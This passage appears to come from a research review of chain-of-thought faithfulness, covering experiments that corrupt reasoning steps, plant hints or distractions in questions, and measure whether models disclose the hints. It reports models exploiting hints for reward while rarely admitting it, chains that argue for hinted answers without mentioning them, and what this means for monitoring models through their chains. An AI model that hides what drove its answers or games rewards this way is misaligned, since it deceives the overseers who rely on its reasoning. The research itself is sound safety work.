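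| | MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 55.3 | 79.7 | 7.8 | 12.4 |
| | MMLU | 40.8 | 7.5 | 29.8 | 62.8 |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1 | 17.7 | 16.7 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 38.5 | 83.9 | 10.9 | 5.1 |
| | MMLU | 52.4 | 51.3 | 46.0 | 2.7 |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2 | 41.0 | 42.3 | 16.8 |

Gemma followed altered steps more often on the sets that were harder for it. On all three sets, Llama was less accurate than Gemma and followed altered steps more often. Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answer comes to depend on its chain of thought as the task approaches the limit of what the model can do.

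The best evidence for this comes from within MMLU, where every question has four options and the researchers used the same five alterations throughout. Error propagation in Gemma was 7.5% in high-school psychology, where the model was right 93% of the time, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where it was right 36% of the time. It was 53.7% in the global facts category.

Alterations also had more effect early in the chain. Gemma followed 33.5% of early alterations, 27.4% of middle ones and 22.5% of late ones. Late alterations had less effect partly because fewer steps remained after them.

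DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B hardly ever followed altered steps on GSM8K or MMLU, despite its low accuracy. Jia and Mu attribute this to a habit of checking that reinforcement learning produces and that this model may have picked up by imitating DeepSeek-R1's chains. However, they altered the numbered steps that the model writes after its long thinking, when it may already have its answer, so the result is weak evidence about errors in the thinking itself. The low accuracy is also suspicious, at 38.5% on GSM8K against about 85% in DeepSeek's published results. Jia and Mu tried two other prompt formats, which made little difference, and suspect the cause is that they always chose the most likely next token.

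### Difficulty or kind of alteration?

GSM8K was the easiest set for Gemma and also the only one where Jia and Mu had altered numbers, so either fact could explain the low rate of error propagation. To separate them, they tried verbal alterations on GSM8K, stating a wrong number with confidence, for example. They also altered numbers in the multistep arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard. Gemma's rates of error propagation were:

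| Alteration | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal | 6.5% | 18.6% |

For the same kind of alteration, errors propagated much more on the harder task. The size of the numerical change made almost no difference. On both tasks, adding 1 to a number had about the same effect as doubling it.

Jia and Mu then fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation it explained, and the kind of alteration for 0.8%. These figures can mislead because they are shares of the explained variation, not of all the variation in behaviour, and because they depend on the mix of continuations, only 939 of which involved numerical changes to multistep arithmetic. In the table, the kind of alteration makes a difference of 46 points on multistep arithmetic. A wrong number corrupts a hard calculation directly, whereas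 the language model can more easily disregard a wrong assertion. On counting objects and evaluating logical expressions, numerical changes had slightly less effect than verbal ones. The effect of an alteration depends both on difficulty and on whether the language model needs what was altered.

The verbal alterations did not allow a clean comparison for Llama on GSM8K, because in 97.7% of cases the model stopped after the confident wrong statement, treating it as the final answer. With numerical alterations, which did allow a comparison, errors propagated about 12% of the time on GSM8K and 78% on multistep arithmetic.

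### How far to trust the labels

Jia and Mu sorted the continuations first with rules based on keywords and wrong answers, then with Claude Haiku as a model judge, a language model that labels another model's output. When a continuation reached the right answer, the judge had to decide whether the model had corrected the altered step or silently ignored it (silent bypass). Its labels depended heavily on the prompt. Across four prompts, the share of these continuations labelled as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

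The researchers re-judged only the continuations they had not already classified as error propagation, so the figure for error propagation could not change across the four prompts. Its stability is therefore not evidence that the label is reliable.

Better evidence comes from two people who independently labelled 500 continuations. They agreed with each other on every case of error propagation. They also agreed with the original labels 96.2% of the time on whether a continuation showed error propagation, but only 76.0% of the time when all three labels were compared. This was mainly because they labelled 86 of the paper's 119 self-corrections as silent bypass. The self-correction rates in the table are therefore probably too high, especially Gemma's 36.3% on MMLU.

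The annotators also found that the program that extracted final answers on BIG-Bench Hard sometimes misread answers that were words or option letters, usually by picking up a stray letter A, and so counted correct answers as error propagation. In a random sample of 25 continuations, the annotators found error propagation in 24%, compared with 44% under the original labels. In a separate sample of 35 that the paper had labelled as error propagation, they confirmed 21. Either correction would reduce the overall BIG-Bench Hard rate from 40.9% to roughly 22–25%, close to the uncorrected rate on MMLU. These samples are small, but the difference between MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard is clearly less certain than the difference between MMLU subjects. The fault should not affect the 64.5% rate on multistep arithmetic, because the program scored numerical answers in another way.

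### Reading the behaviour from inside the model

Jia and Mu also recorded Gemma's internal activations before, at and after the altered step. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take these activations as input, to predict how the continuation would turn out. The best probe distinguished error propagation from the other outcomes with 86.2% accuracy. The best probe for silent bypass reached 79.4%, 12 percentage points better than always guessing the most common label.

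An earlier version of the probe told all three behaviours apart with 99.9% accuracy. Its labels came from keyword rules that partly reflected which alteration the researchers had used, and the probe had apparently learned to recognise the alteration. With labels from the model judge, accuracy fell to 75.0%. On 198 continuations labelled by a person, the probe for silent bypass was 66.7% accurate, compared with 60.6% for guessing silent bypass every time.

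Jia and Mu tested whether the activations that the probes read also control the behaviour by steering the model, which means changing its activations while it runs. They added or subtracted the direction that the probe associated with error propagation, at various strengths. In 726 attempts on cases of silent bypass, the model never switched to a wrong answer. Cases of error propagation stayed wrong more than nine times out of ten, and random directions worked no better or worse. Using eight directions at once, at the strongest setting, changed 14 of 57 cases of error propagation.

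The probes therefore detect something that correlates with the behaviour but doesn't control it. They may partly be detecting the type of question, since Gemma propagated errors about ten times as often on BIG-Bench Hard as on GSM8K, according to the original labels. That would also explain why steering had so little effect, but the experiments don't establish it.

### Why the two studies disagree about arithmetic

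An arithmetic error in a GSM8K solution lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy by 56 points in Aravindan and Kejriwal's experiment, while Jia and Mu found error propagation in only 3.9% of Gemma 2 9B's continuations on the same question set. Differences between the models must explain some of this gap, because the 3B and 4B models that did worst were smaller than any that Jia and Mu tested. But they cannot explain all of it, because Llama 3.1 8B, which both studies tested, lost 35 of its 96 correct answers in Aravindan and Kejriwal's experiment and followed only 12.4% of the alterations in Jia and Mu's.

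A more important difference is that Jia and Mu kept only problems the model had already solved, while Aravindan and Kejriwal describe no such filter. A model that cannot solve a problem alone may still finish it from a correct beginning, but it cannot recover from a wrong one. Suppose Llama can solve 55 of 100 problems alone, as in Jia and Mu's test, and follows 12.4% of the errors planted in those 55. It would still get about 48 right, and would need only 13 of the other 45 to reach the 61 that Aravindan and Kejriwal observed. The filter could therefore account for the entire gap. It would explain less if Llama can really solve more than 55%, which is plausible given how low DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored in the same set-up.

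The two studies' alterations also differed more than they seem to. Of Jia and Mu's 2,189 altered continuations for Gemma on GSM8K, 1,714 had a swapped operator, and only 2.6% of those led to error propagation. If the swap turns 5 + 3 = 8 into 5 − 3 = 8, the model can still use the correct result in the next step. Changed numbers, which are closer to what Aravindan and Kejriwal did, led to error propagation in 8.6% of cases. The average of 3.9% mostly reflects the operator swaps, which are the milder alteration.

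The source of the solution that the model continues may also matter. Aravindan and Kejriwal gave the model a partial solution from the dataset and asked it to complete it, which could suggest that the given part is reliable. They describe GPT-4o mini as treating the partial solution as trustworthy. Jia and Mu's models continued text that the models had mostly generated themselves. Neither study varied the source separately, so its effect is unknown.

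Where the researchers cut the text probably explains little, because Jia and Mu cut it right after the altered step, and Aravindan and Kejriwal's examples of arithmetic errors also end at the altered equation.

An experiment could settle the question by inserting the same wrong result into Llama's own solutions and the dataset's solutions to the same problems, then reporting results separately for the problems Llama can solve alone. Until that is done, the low figure applies to 7B to 9B models continuing their own correct work, and the high figure to 3B and 4B models completing a solution that someone else began.

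### Changing only the final result

In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) tested five large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (about 670B) and four whose developers have not disclosed their sizes. They took a correct chain from DeepSeek-R1 and changed one or more digits in its stated results, but left all the working intact. They then gave each model the question and the altered chain, presented as the model's "previous thought".

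In one case, the researchers changed the correct product, 159,973,388,714,262, to 159,973,389,714,262. DeepSeek-R1 listed the correct partial products and added them correctly until the last line, where it copied the false total it had been given.

On word problems, three of the five models always adopted the false digit, while o3-mini never did. The effect disappeared when the researchers both warned DeepSeek-R1 that the earlier reasoning was wrong and forced it to begin its reply by starting over. The models noticed the error more easily when more digits had been changed. By contrast, the size of the error hardly mattered for Gemma 2 9B on GSM8K and multistep arithmetic, but a single wrong digit in a 15-digit product is unusually hard to spot.

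This evidence is thin. Cui and colleagues tested no small models and used only six word problems, plus some long additions and multiplications. On half of the word problems, DeepSeek-R1 stopped without giving a final answer. The experiment does show why the place of an alteration matters. The model can stop after a wrong final result, but after a wrong intermediate step it still has more steps to work through, which may bring it back to the question.

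### Removing one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted sentences instead of corrupting them. They call a sentence necessary if the answer changes without it, and sufficient if the model can recover the answer from that sentence alone. Their score multiplies the share of necessary sentences by the share that are not sufficient, so a high score means the model needs the whole chain. The test works without output probabilities, so it can be used on models available only through a paid interface, and it costs one or two dollars per model and task.

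They tested 16 main models, all large or of undisclosed size, and called the chains of most general-purpose ones decorative. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, removing a sentence from the chain changed GPT-5.4's answer 0.1% of the time, compared with 88% for OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model. They use the term "scaffolding" for chains that improve accuracy although no single sentence matters much. For example, Kimi-K2.5, which has about 1 trillion parameters, scored 2% on GSM8K without a chain and 96% with one, but removing a sentence changed only 1.4% of its answers.

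They also tested six small models of 0.8B to 8B, with 100 examples each. On average, 8% of the sentences were necessary on film reviews and 55% on GSM8K, compared with 8.8% on GSM8K for GPT-5.4 and 3.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2 (about 670B). This fits Jia and Mu's conclusion that chains matter more when the task is hard for the model. However, the average could hide large differences between the six models, and a model that often changes its answers for no particular reason would also seem to have many necessary sentences. Nemotron-Ultra, one of the large models, had 89% necessary sentences on GSM8K but got only 43% of the problems right.

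The test can also err in the other direction. If someone deletes 3 × 4 = 12 from the chain about the pens, the answer stays the same even if the model depends completely on the chain, because the next sentence, 12 − 5 = 7, still contains the 12. An unchanged answer after removing single sentences is therefore not enough to call a chain "decorative". Researchers would need to remove or corrupt every sentence that carries the same information.

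Basu and Chakraborty attribute high scores to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks rather than to long thinking itself. xAI has not disclosed how it trained Grok-4, so they classified the model by its behaviour, which makes their comparison partly circular. They also cite work by Han and colleagues in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers made chains of thought 10 to 14 points less faithful.

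### When a model ignores an error

Suppose again that someone changes 12 to 15 and the model still answers 7. That is the right behaviour for a person who only wants to know how many pens are left, but the chain no longer explains why the model answered 7, because it now contains 15 and the answer came from somewhere else.

A model that can easily multiply 3 by 4 without writing it down doesn't need the written 12, so changing it to 15 does no harm. A model that can't do the calculation any other way has to use the written number, even when it's wrong. Errors therefore propagate more often on harder problems, and a low propagation rate can mean both that the model is competent and that its answer doesn't depend on the written steps.

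A model that ignores a false step might still have used a true one. It might use the written 12 whenever that number agrees with the question, and recalculate only when something looks wrong. If the model writes "wait, that should be 12", we know at least that it read the step. If it silently bypasses the step, we can't tell from the text whether it checked and rejected the step or never used it. It would therefore help most to distinguish explicit corrections from silent bypasses, but the judge's verdict on this depended heavily on its prompt.

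Jia and Mu point out that, for people who monitor models by reading their chains, this means that on easy tasks an error in the chain may be a false alarm, and an error-free chain may have had nothing to do with the answer. On hard tasks the chain does affect the answer, but the model is likely to follow an error to the end unless somebody steps in quickly.

Training models to depend on the chain is also risky. Basu and Chakraborty found that models with high dependence scores were more inclined to go along with a user's false claims. They therefore propose lowering a model's score in proportion to this tendency. Across 11 models, the adjusted score correlated at 0.66 with the ability to detect errors.

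When told to explain why each step was necessary, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote more steps, but the share that were necessary rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. The paper proposes LC-CoSR, a training method that rewards a model when its answer depends on its individual steps and uses a mathematical bound meant to keep training stable. The reported average reward is −0.13, compared with −0.34 for two existing methods. This reward measures how well training met its own target, and a model could improve it by becoming easier to mislead. To count as a solution, the method would also have to produce models that keep their accuracy and withstand planted errors.

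## Experiments that plant a hint or distraction in the question

Altering a chain of thought can show whether the answer depends on it, but not whether the chain leaves out something that decided the answer. To test for such omissions, researchers alter the question. They ask a multiple-choice question without a hint, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. The hint disclosure rate is the percentage of answers switching to that option whose chains mention the hint. If 30 out of 100 answers switch, and 12 of those 30 chains mention the hint, the rate is 40%. The other 70 questions don't count, so a model that rarely follows hints can still have a low disclosure rate.

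Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe one version, in which the researchers ordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 (sizes undisclosed) often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The pattern never appeared in the chains, which contained detailed arguments for whichever option the model had picked.

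Later studies mostly copied the version of the experiment in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which put six kinds of hint into questions from MMLU and GPQA. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (size undisclosed) mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 (671B) 39%. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the rate of disclosure slightly before it levelled off. When reinforcement learning instead led the models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in under 2% of their chains.

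### Two small models among twelve

Chen and colleagues tested only two models, neither of them small. Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, including AI2's OLMo-3-7B-Think and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B. Each model answered 300 MMLU questions and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. For each question, Young picked one of the three wrong options at random, and all six hints pointed to it.

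Five of the hints were text claiming that a Stanford professor favoured the option, that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, that the question's metadata listed it as the answer, that the grading program expected it, or that someone had got it from the answer key without permission. The sixth hint moved the option to position A without adding any text. Young left this hint out of the disclosure rates.

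These are the results for the two small models and four larger ones, in percent. Claude Sonnet 4 (size undisclosed) judged disclosure in the fourth column, and a combination of keyword rules and three other model judges did so in the last:

| Model | Parameters | Answers moved by hints | Disclosed (Claude) | Disclosed (keywords and panel) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 7B | 26.3 | 56.9 | 80.2 |
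| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 9B | 24.9 | 60.9 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 44.6 | 68.3 | 98.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 32B | 34.0 | 81.0 | 71.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 36.8 | 56.3 | 66.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 41.2 | 74.8 | 94.8 |

According to Claude, the small models failed to disclose the hint in about 40% of cases. The 4-point difference between the models could easily be due to chance, since each rate comes from only several hundred cases.

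The small models were also among the four whose answers hints changed least. Relying on a chain of thought is risky when a hint changes the answer and the chain does not disclose it. Multiplying the share of answers changed by the share undisclosed gives roughly 11% of hinted questions for OLMo-3-7B-Think, 10% for Nemotron-Nano-9B and 10% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 is no safer than the two small models by this measure, because it discloses hints more often but also follows them more often.

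Size explained little of the variation in disclosure across the 12 models. Young measured size by the number of parameters each model uses per token, which in many large models is a small fraction of the total. A straight line fitted to disclosure against size, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 7% of the variation (R² = 0.07). QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think are the same size but 25 points apart in disclosure. Young concludes that training matters more than size. That is plausible, but the models differ in too many ways to identify which part of the training is responsible. Only two models are below 12B, so the comparison provides very little evidence about differences among small ones.

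Disclosure varied a lot with the kind of hint. Here are the rates over all 12 models:

| Hint | Answers moved | Disclosed (Claude) | Disclosed (keywords and panel) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer in the metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer the grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
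| Answer from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young had expected models to disclose the metadata and grader hints least, because these seemed subtler. Young suggests that the actual order was different because training may discourage models from admitting that they deferred to someone, while encouraging them to point out anything unethical.

Chance may also explain part of the pattern. Any change to a prompt can make an uncertain model switch answers, and sometimes the new answer will happen to be the hinted one. In those cases the chain has no influence from the hint to disclose. Young did not run a control with an added sentence that pointed to no answer, but moving the target option to position A changed 186 answers, about 3% of the runs, which gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. If the same number switched to the target by accident after the hint about an earlier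 answer, they would make up 29% of its 650 cases. Removing them would raise disclosure from 35.5% to about 50%, which would still be the lowest rate. For the hint about unauthorised access, 186 accidental cases would make little difference. The problem could be worse for small models on hard questions, where they are often unsure. OLMo-3-7B-Think got only 49.2% of GPQA Diamond right without hints.

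These hints all work on models that nobody has tampered with. Someone can also plant a trigger in a model during training, and the behaviour it sets off can survive standard safety training.

### What counts as disclosing a hint

Young's keyword rules immediately accept any chain that contains a phrase such as "professor thinks". Only chains without a matching phrase go to the panel of three model judges, which decides by majority. The rules would therefore accept a chain that reads "the professor thinks it's C, but let me check", works through the chemistry and ends up at C, even though it mentions the hint without saying that the hint decided the answer.

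Claude had the harder task of judging whether each chain depended on the hint to reach its answer. Young calls such a hint "load-bearing", but here the term reflects only Claude's reading of the chain, since nobody altered the chain to check. The two methods disagree most about hints involving a professor, because nearly all the chains mention the professor but Claude thought that only about half relied on the hint. In a further comparison of classifiers that Young cites, agreement on these hints was as low as 0.06 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

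Overall, the disclosure rate was 69.7% by Claude's labels and 82.6% by the other method. The ranking of the models in the table above isn't really stable either, although Young says it is. Qwen3.5-27B is seventh of the 12 by Claude's labels and first by the other method. By Claude's labels, the 32B OLMo model discloses hints much more often than the 7B one (81.0% against 56.9%), but by the other method it discloses them less often (71.9% against 80.2%).

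Young checked the two methods against each other rather than against human labels, so we don't know which is more accurate. There is particular reason to doubt the results for OLMo-3-7B-Think, which wrote the longest chains, with a median of 3,818 tokens. The panel received at most 4,000 characters of each chain, or roughly a quarter of a typical chain from this model at about four characters per token. If Claude received the same shortened text, it may have missed later disclosures.

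### Why DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% and 74.8%

Young gives three possible reasons why DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints almost twice as often as in Chen and colleagues' test. First, Young's hints were more explicit. For example, Chen and colleagues conveyed the grader's expected answer in a snippet of Python code, whereas Young stated it in plain English. Young's hint about unauthorised access also included an instruction to use the information. Second, the online service that ran the model may have had a newer version of it. Third, Young thinks Claude applied a broader definition of acknowledgment than the earlier study did.

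The first reason seems the most convincing. The third is doubtful, because Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, write that Chen and colleagues required the chain to acknowledge using the hint, not just mention it. Young's question to Claude was about equally demanding. The mix of hints probably matters too. The two kinds that models disclosed most often also changed the most answers, so they made up 59% of the cases in Young's overall average.

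Other studies of DeepSeek-R1 have found different disclosure rates. Chua and Evans, cited by Barez and colleagues, found that it mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3 (about 670B parameters), which has no special training in long reasoning. Cornish and Rogers, cited by Young, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Disclosure rates therefore depend on the model, the hints and the judge, and it's not safe to compare rates from two studies unless all three match.

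### Mentioned in the thinking, missing from the answer

Reasoning models produce a long stretch of thinking and then a reply to the user, and many products show only the reply. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both the thinking and the reply in 10,506 cases from the same experiment for words connected with the hint. The words appeared in both in 32.4% of cases, only in the thinking in 55.4%, only in the reply in 0.5% and in neither in 11.8%.

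The words appeared in the thinking but not in the reply in 58.9% of cases for OLMo-3-7B-Think, 88.3% for the larger OLMo model and 32.2% for Nemotron-Nano-9B. Nemotron's lower figure doesn't necessarily mean it is more open, since it seems to mention hints less often overall. None of the 819 replies from GPT-OSS-120B (117B) contained any of the words, although 93.0% of its thinking texts did.

Young describes this as models suppressing what they have noticed. A simpler explanation is that replies are short, and one that gives only a letter and a sentence of justification leaves out nearly everything in the thinking, including most of the sound reasoning. The figures for how often the thinking acknowledges a hint are also probably too high, because the keyword lists include everyday words, such as "consistent" and "previously" for the supposed earlier answer, "source" for metadata and "evaluation"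 for the grader. A chain of several thousand tokens about physics could easily contain "consistent" without acknowledging any hint. It is still good advice to read the thinking when trying to catch a hint's influence, because the reply will often not mention it.

### Chains that steer the answer and hide the hint

When a chain leaves out the hint, the model may have picked the professor's answer, C, before reasoning and then made up a justification. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this by asking the model, after every step, to answer based on its reasoning so far. They recorded the probability it gave to the option it eventually chose. If the model picks its answer before reasoning, this probability should be high from the start and stay there.

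They used questions on common sense, law-school admission tests, short mysteries and graduate-level science, most of them from sets where earlier work had found that chains hardly improve accuracy. They compared three groups of models:

| Group | Models | Answer changed after the chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, Llama 8B | 25% |
| Reasoning, trained with reinforcement learning | Qwen3 32B, QwQ-32B | 24% |
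| Reasoning, made by distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 7B and 32B, Llama 8B | 65% |

In the instruction-tuned models, confidence was mostly flat, except on the hard science questions. In the distilled models, it rose during the chain, often sharply near the last step. Qwen3 32B's confidence was also mostly flat, while QwQ-32B's fluctuated more without a change in its answer. When the two models trained with reinforcement learning changed an answer, they were more likely than the instruction-tuned models to change it to the right one.

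The distilled models relied on their chains more, but the instruction-tuned models often matched their final accuracy. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that the distilled models started out much less certain. The researchers suggest that these models learned general procedures from DeepSeek-R1's chains and had not gone through the further training on human preferences that may reward good-looking explanations. Distillation may instead have made the models bad at answering without a chain, which would also produce many changed answers. The comparison doesn't cover small models trained directly with reinforcement learning, because both models in that group have 32B parameters.

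These results also help explain why DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B hardly ever followed errors that Jia and Mu planted in the steps after its thinking. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured the thinking itself, on other questions, and found that it often changed the same model's answers. So the model's answers may well depend on its thinking and very little on the write-up that follows.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues then added either a professor's opinion or an answer in the metadata, and used GPT-4.1 (size undisclosed) to judge whether each chain acknowledged using it. The distilled 7B and 8B models often produced chains that led them to the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint. Their confidence in that answer started low and rose during the chain. On the science questions, by contrast, QwQ-32B's chains acknowledged the hint, but its confidence in the hinted answer was high before the chain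 began and barely changed.

Tests that alter a chain measure whether it affects the answer, while tests that plant a hint measure whether the chain discloses the hint, so a model can pass either kind of test and fail the other.

### Is an omission unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough on its own to explain a model's answer, but can be part of an explanation once other methods have validated it. In their view, a faithful chain has to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they led to the answer, though it doesn't have to list every operation inside the model. A hint that changed the answer is a causally important factor, so a chain that omits it is unfaithful by this standard.

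This is a concern because so many people rely on chains of thought. GPT-4o (size undisclosed) was given 1,000 recent papers that used them, and it classified 217 as building a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the chain reflects the model's computation. In medicine, 14 of 35 papers did so.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that failing to mention the hint doesn't prove a chain unfaithful, though they don't claim that all chains are faithful. A transformer does many things in parallel, and a chain has to put them into a single sequence of sentences, so it will always leave something out. In their view, a chain that omits the hint may still give a true account of other things that mattered.

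Their evidence comes mainly from small instruction-tuned models. On ARC-Easy, a set of 2,376 school science questions, they got these results:

| Model | Hint | Answers moved | Chains that disclosed the hint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Professor | 161 | 3 (1.9%) |
| | Metadata | 160 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Professor | 1,427 | 246 (17.2%) |
| | Metadata | 2,282 | 10 (0.4%) |
| Llama 3 8B | Professor | 345 | 27 (7.8%) |
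| | Metadata | 1,125 | 2 (0.2%) |

On easy questions, Gemma 3 4B switched from its own answer to the one in the metadata 96% of the time and almost never said so. Young's two small reasoning models had far higher disclosure rates, 57% and 61%. The studies used different questions, hints and judges, but Chua and Evans also found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, disclosed hints more often than DeepSeek-V3. Training models to reason at length probably makes them disclose hints more often.

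Of the 318 Llama 3 8B chains that failed to disclose the professor's opinion, only 78 were usable for further tests, largely because many of the others were empty or consisted of a repeated end marker. With the metadata hint, 109 of 1,123 such chains were usable. Empty chains count as failures to disclose the hint, but they aren't misleading explanations.

Zaman and Srivastava ran two other tests on the chains that had not disclosed the hint. The first replaced the whole chain with three dots, and the chain passed if the answer changed, since that showed the chain had mattered. With the professor's opinion as the hint on ARC-Easy, 45% of Gemma 3 4B's chains and 39% of Llama 3.2 3B's passed. The second test, developed by Tutek and colleagues, trains the model to forget one step of the chain at a time and then asks for an answer without any chain. The chain passes if forgetting any single step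 changes the answer. Of the chains this test could be used on, 34% of Gemma's and 65% of Llama 3.2 3B's passed. Largely different chains pass the two tests, because the forgetting test applies only where the model gives the same answer with and without its chain. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps, none of the 83 Gemma chains that did not disclose the professor's opinion passed either test.

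They also separated the hint's direct effect from its effect through the chain. They attached a chain written under the hint's influence to the original question, which had no hint. If the hinted answer became more probable, the chain must have carried some of the hint's influence. This happened with the professor's opinion for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the models did not disclose the hint in the chains. With the metadata hint, more of the effect usually came directly from the hint. In one chain, the model justified the hinted answer by treating an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear of obstacles.

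This is good evidence that such chains are not just written after the fact, but they can still be misleading. The electrical path is a bad argument that the model probably would not have made without the hint, and it helped lead the model to the wrong answer. Two descriptions fit this behaviour. Lewis-Lim and colleagues, who saw it in distilled models, called the chains unfaithful, while Zaman and Srivastava count the chain's influence on the answer in its favour.

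Much of the dispute is therefore about what the word "faithful" should cover. Barez and colleagues include completeness, at least for important causes, while Zaman and Srivastava want to judge it separately. But Barez and colleagues treat some omissions less severely than others. They call a chain "lossy, not false" when the model uses a memorised shortcut without mentioning it, but actively misleading when the model argues for a hinted answer.

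For someone reading a single chain, what matters most is whether it would give them false expectations about the model's answers. If a chain gives three medical reasons for a diagnosis but omits that the referring doctor had already suggested it, all three reasons may have played some part, but the reader will wrongly expect the same diagnosis without the doctor's suggestion. Barez and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a low disclosure rate doesn't make the rest of the chain worthless, and that a single test can't settle the matter. A perfect disclosure rate wouldn't settle it either, because models can also write unfaithful chains when nobody has planted a hint.

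### Sampling more chains

If a chain omits the hint for lack of room, a model that answers many times should mention it sooner or later. Zaman and Srivastava measure this with faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k chains discloses the hint. They sample many answers to the same hinted question and keep the n that moved to the hinted option. If c of those disclose the hint, then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

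where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains out of n. Suppose 10 chains moved to the hinted answer and 2 of them mention the professor. A single chain drawn at random mentions him with probability 0.2. For five chains, there are 252 possible selections, and 56 of them contain neither of the two, so faithful@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. If no chain ever mentions the professor, the measure stays at 0 however many chains one draws.

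With 128 samples per question, Gemma 3 4B came close to 0.9 at k = 16 for the professor's opinion hint, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. Drawing more chains usually made little difference for the metadata hint or for the hint that marked the suggested option with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that many chains are merely incomplete. They answer the objection that they are just picking out lucky cases by arguing that luck would produce similar growth for every kind of hint.

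That reply is weak, because the hints start from very different rates. If each chain from Gemma has a 17% chance of mentioning the professor, as on ARC-Easy, then 16 independent chains will include at least one mention about 95% of the time. With the 0.4% rate for metadata, the figure is about 6%. Pure luck would therefore produce one steep curve and one nearly flat one, much like the curves they found. (This is only a rough comparison, since the rates come from the model's most likely chain for each question and some questions surely prompt more disclosure than others.)

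The measure also doesn't test whether the chains were too short. Zaman and Srivastava sampled more chains rather than longer ones, because a model may stop early anyway and forcing it to continue could make it behave strangely. A user normally sees only one chain, so the relevant figure for them is faithful@1. The method could still help an auditor, who can sample 16 chains and look for any that mention an influence the others leave out.

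The labels used in these experiments are unreliable. Those from the model judge, gpt-oss-20b (about 20B), matched human labels on 80% of 100 chains, but that is easy to achieve because most chains don't disclose the hint. Only 36% of the chains it marked as disclosing the hint did so, and it found only 31% of those that did. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and forgetting tests on chains that contained no words from the hint, and the results were similar. This supports their claim that many of these chains pass other tests, but not the faithful@k figures, which depend on how well the judge detects disclosure.

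### Irrelevant facts in word problems

A distraction adds an irrelevant detail that the model may misuse, without suggesting any particular answer. Suppose three boxes hold four pens each, two of the pens are green, and someone gives five away. A model that uses every number in the question might calculate 12 − 5 − 2 and answer 5 instead of 7.

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added an irrelevant sentence to GSM8K problems, and the models of the time made many more mistakes. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information helped, as did self-consistency, which means sampling several answers and taking the most common one. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) added details that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. In a problem about the total number of kiwis someone picked over three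 days, they mentioned that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five. Ordinary school problems rarely contain unneeded numbers, so a habit of using every number would go unnoticed on the original questions.

In Aravindan and Kejriwal's 2026 experiments, irrelevant remarks did little harm to 3B to 8B models. But those remarks came in a solution that already contained the right calculations, so the models didn't have to decide which facts to use, which is where models went wrong on the kiwi problem. The result isn't evidence that small models have learned to ignore an irrelevant number in the question. Formal deduction problems with irrelevant rules test the same ability, and their correct steps are known exactly.

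Errors caused by a distraction are easier to spot than errors caused by a hint, because the model usually writes the mistake down. If it wrongly subtracts the green pens, a reader can find the subtraction by checking the steps against the question. But a model that follows a professor's opinion may never mention the professor in its chain of thought.

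## Deduction tests with answers known by construction

A program can generate a deduction problem by choosing rules and then working out what follows from them. Researchers using the problem know the right answer and every step of the proof, so they can check a language model's written steps automatically.

### True, false and undetermined

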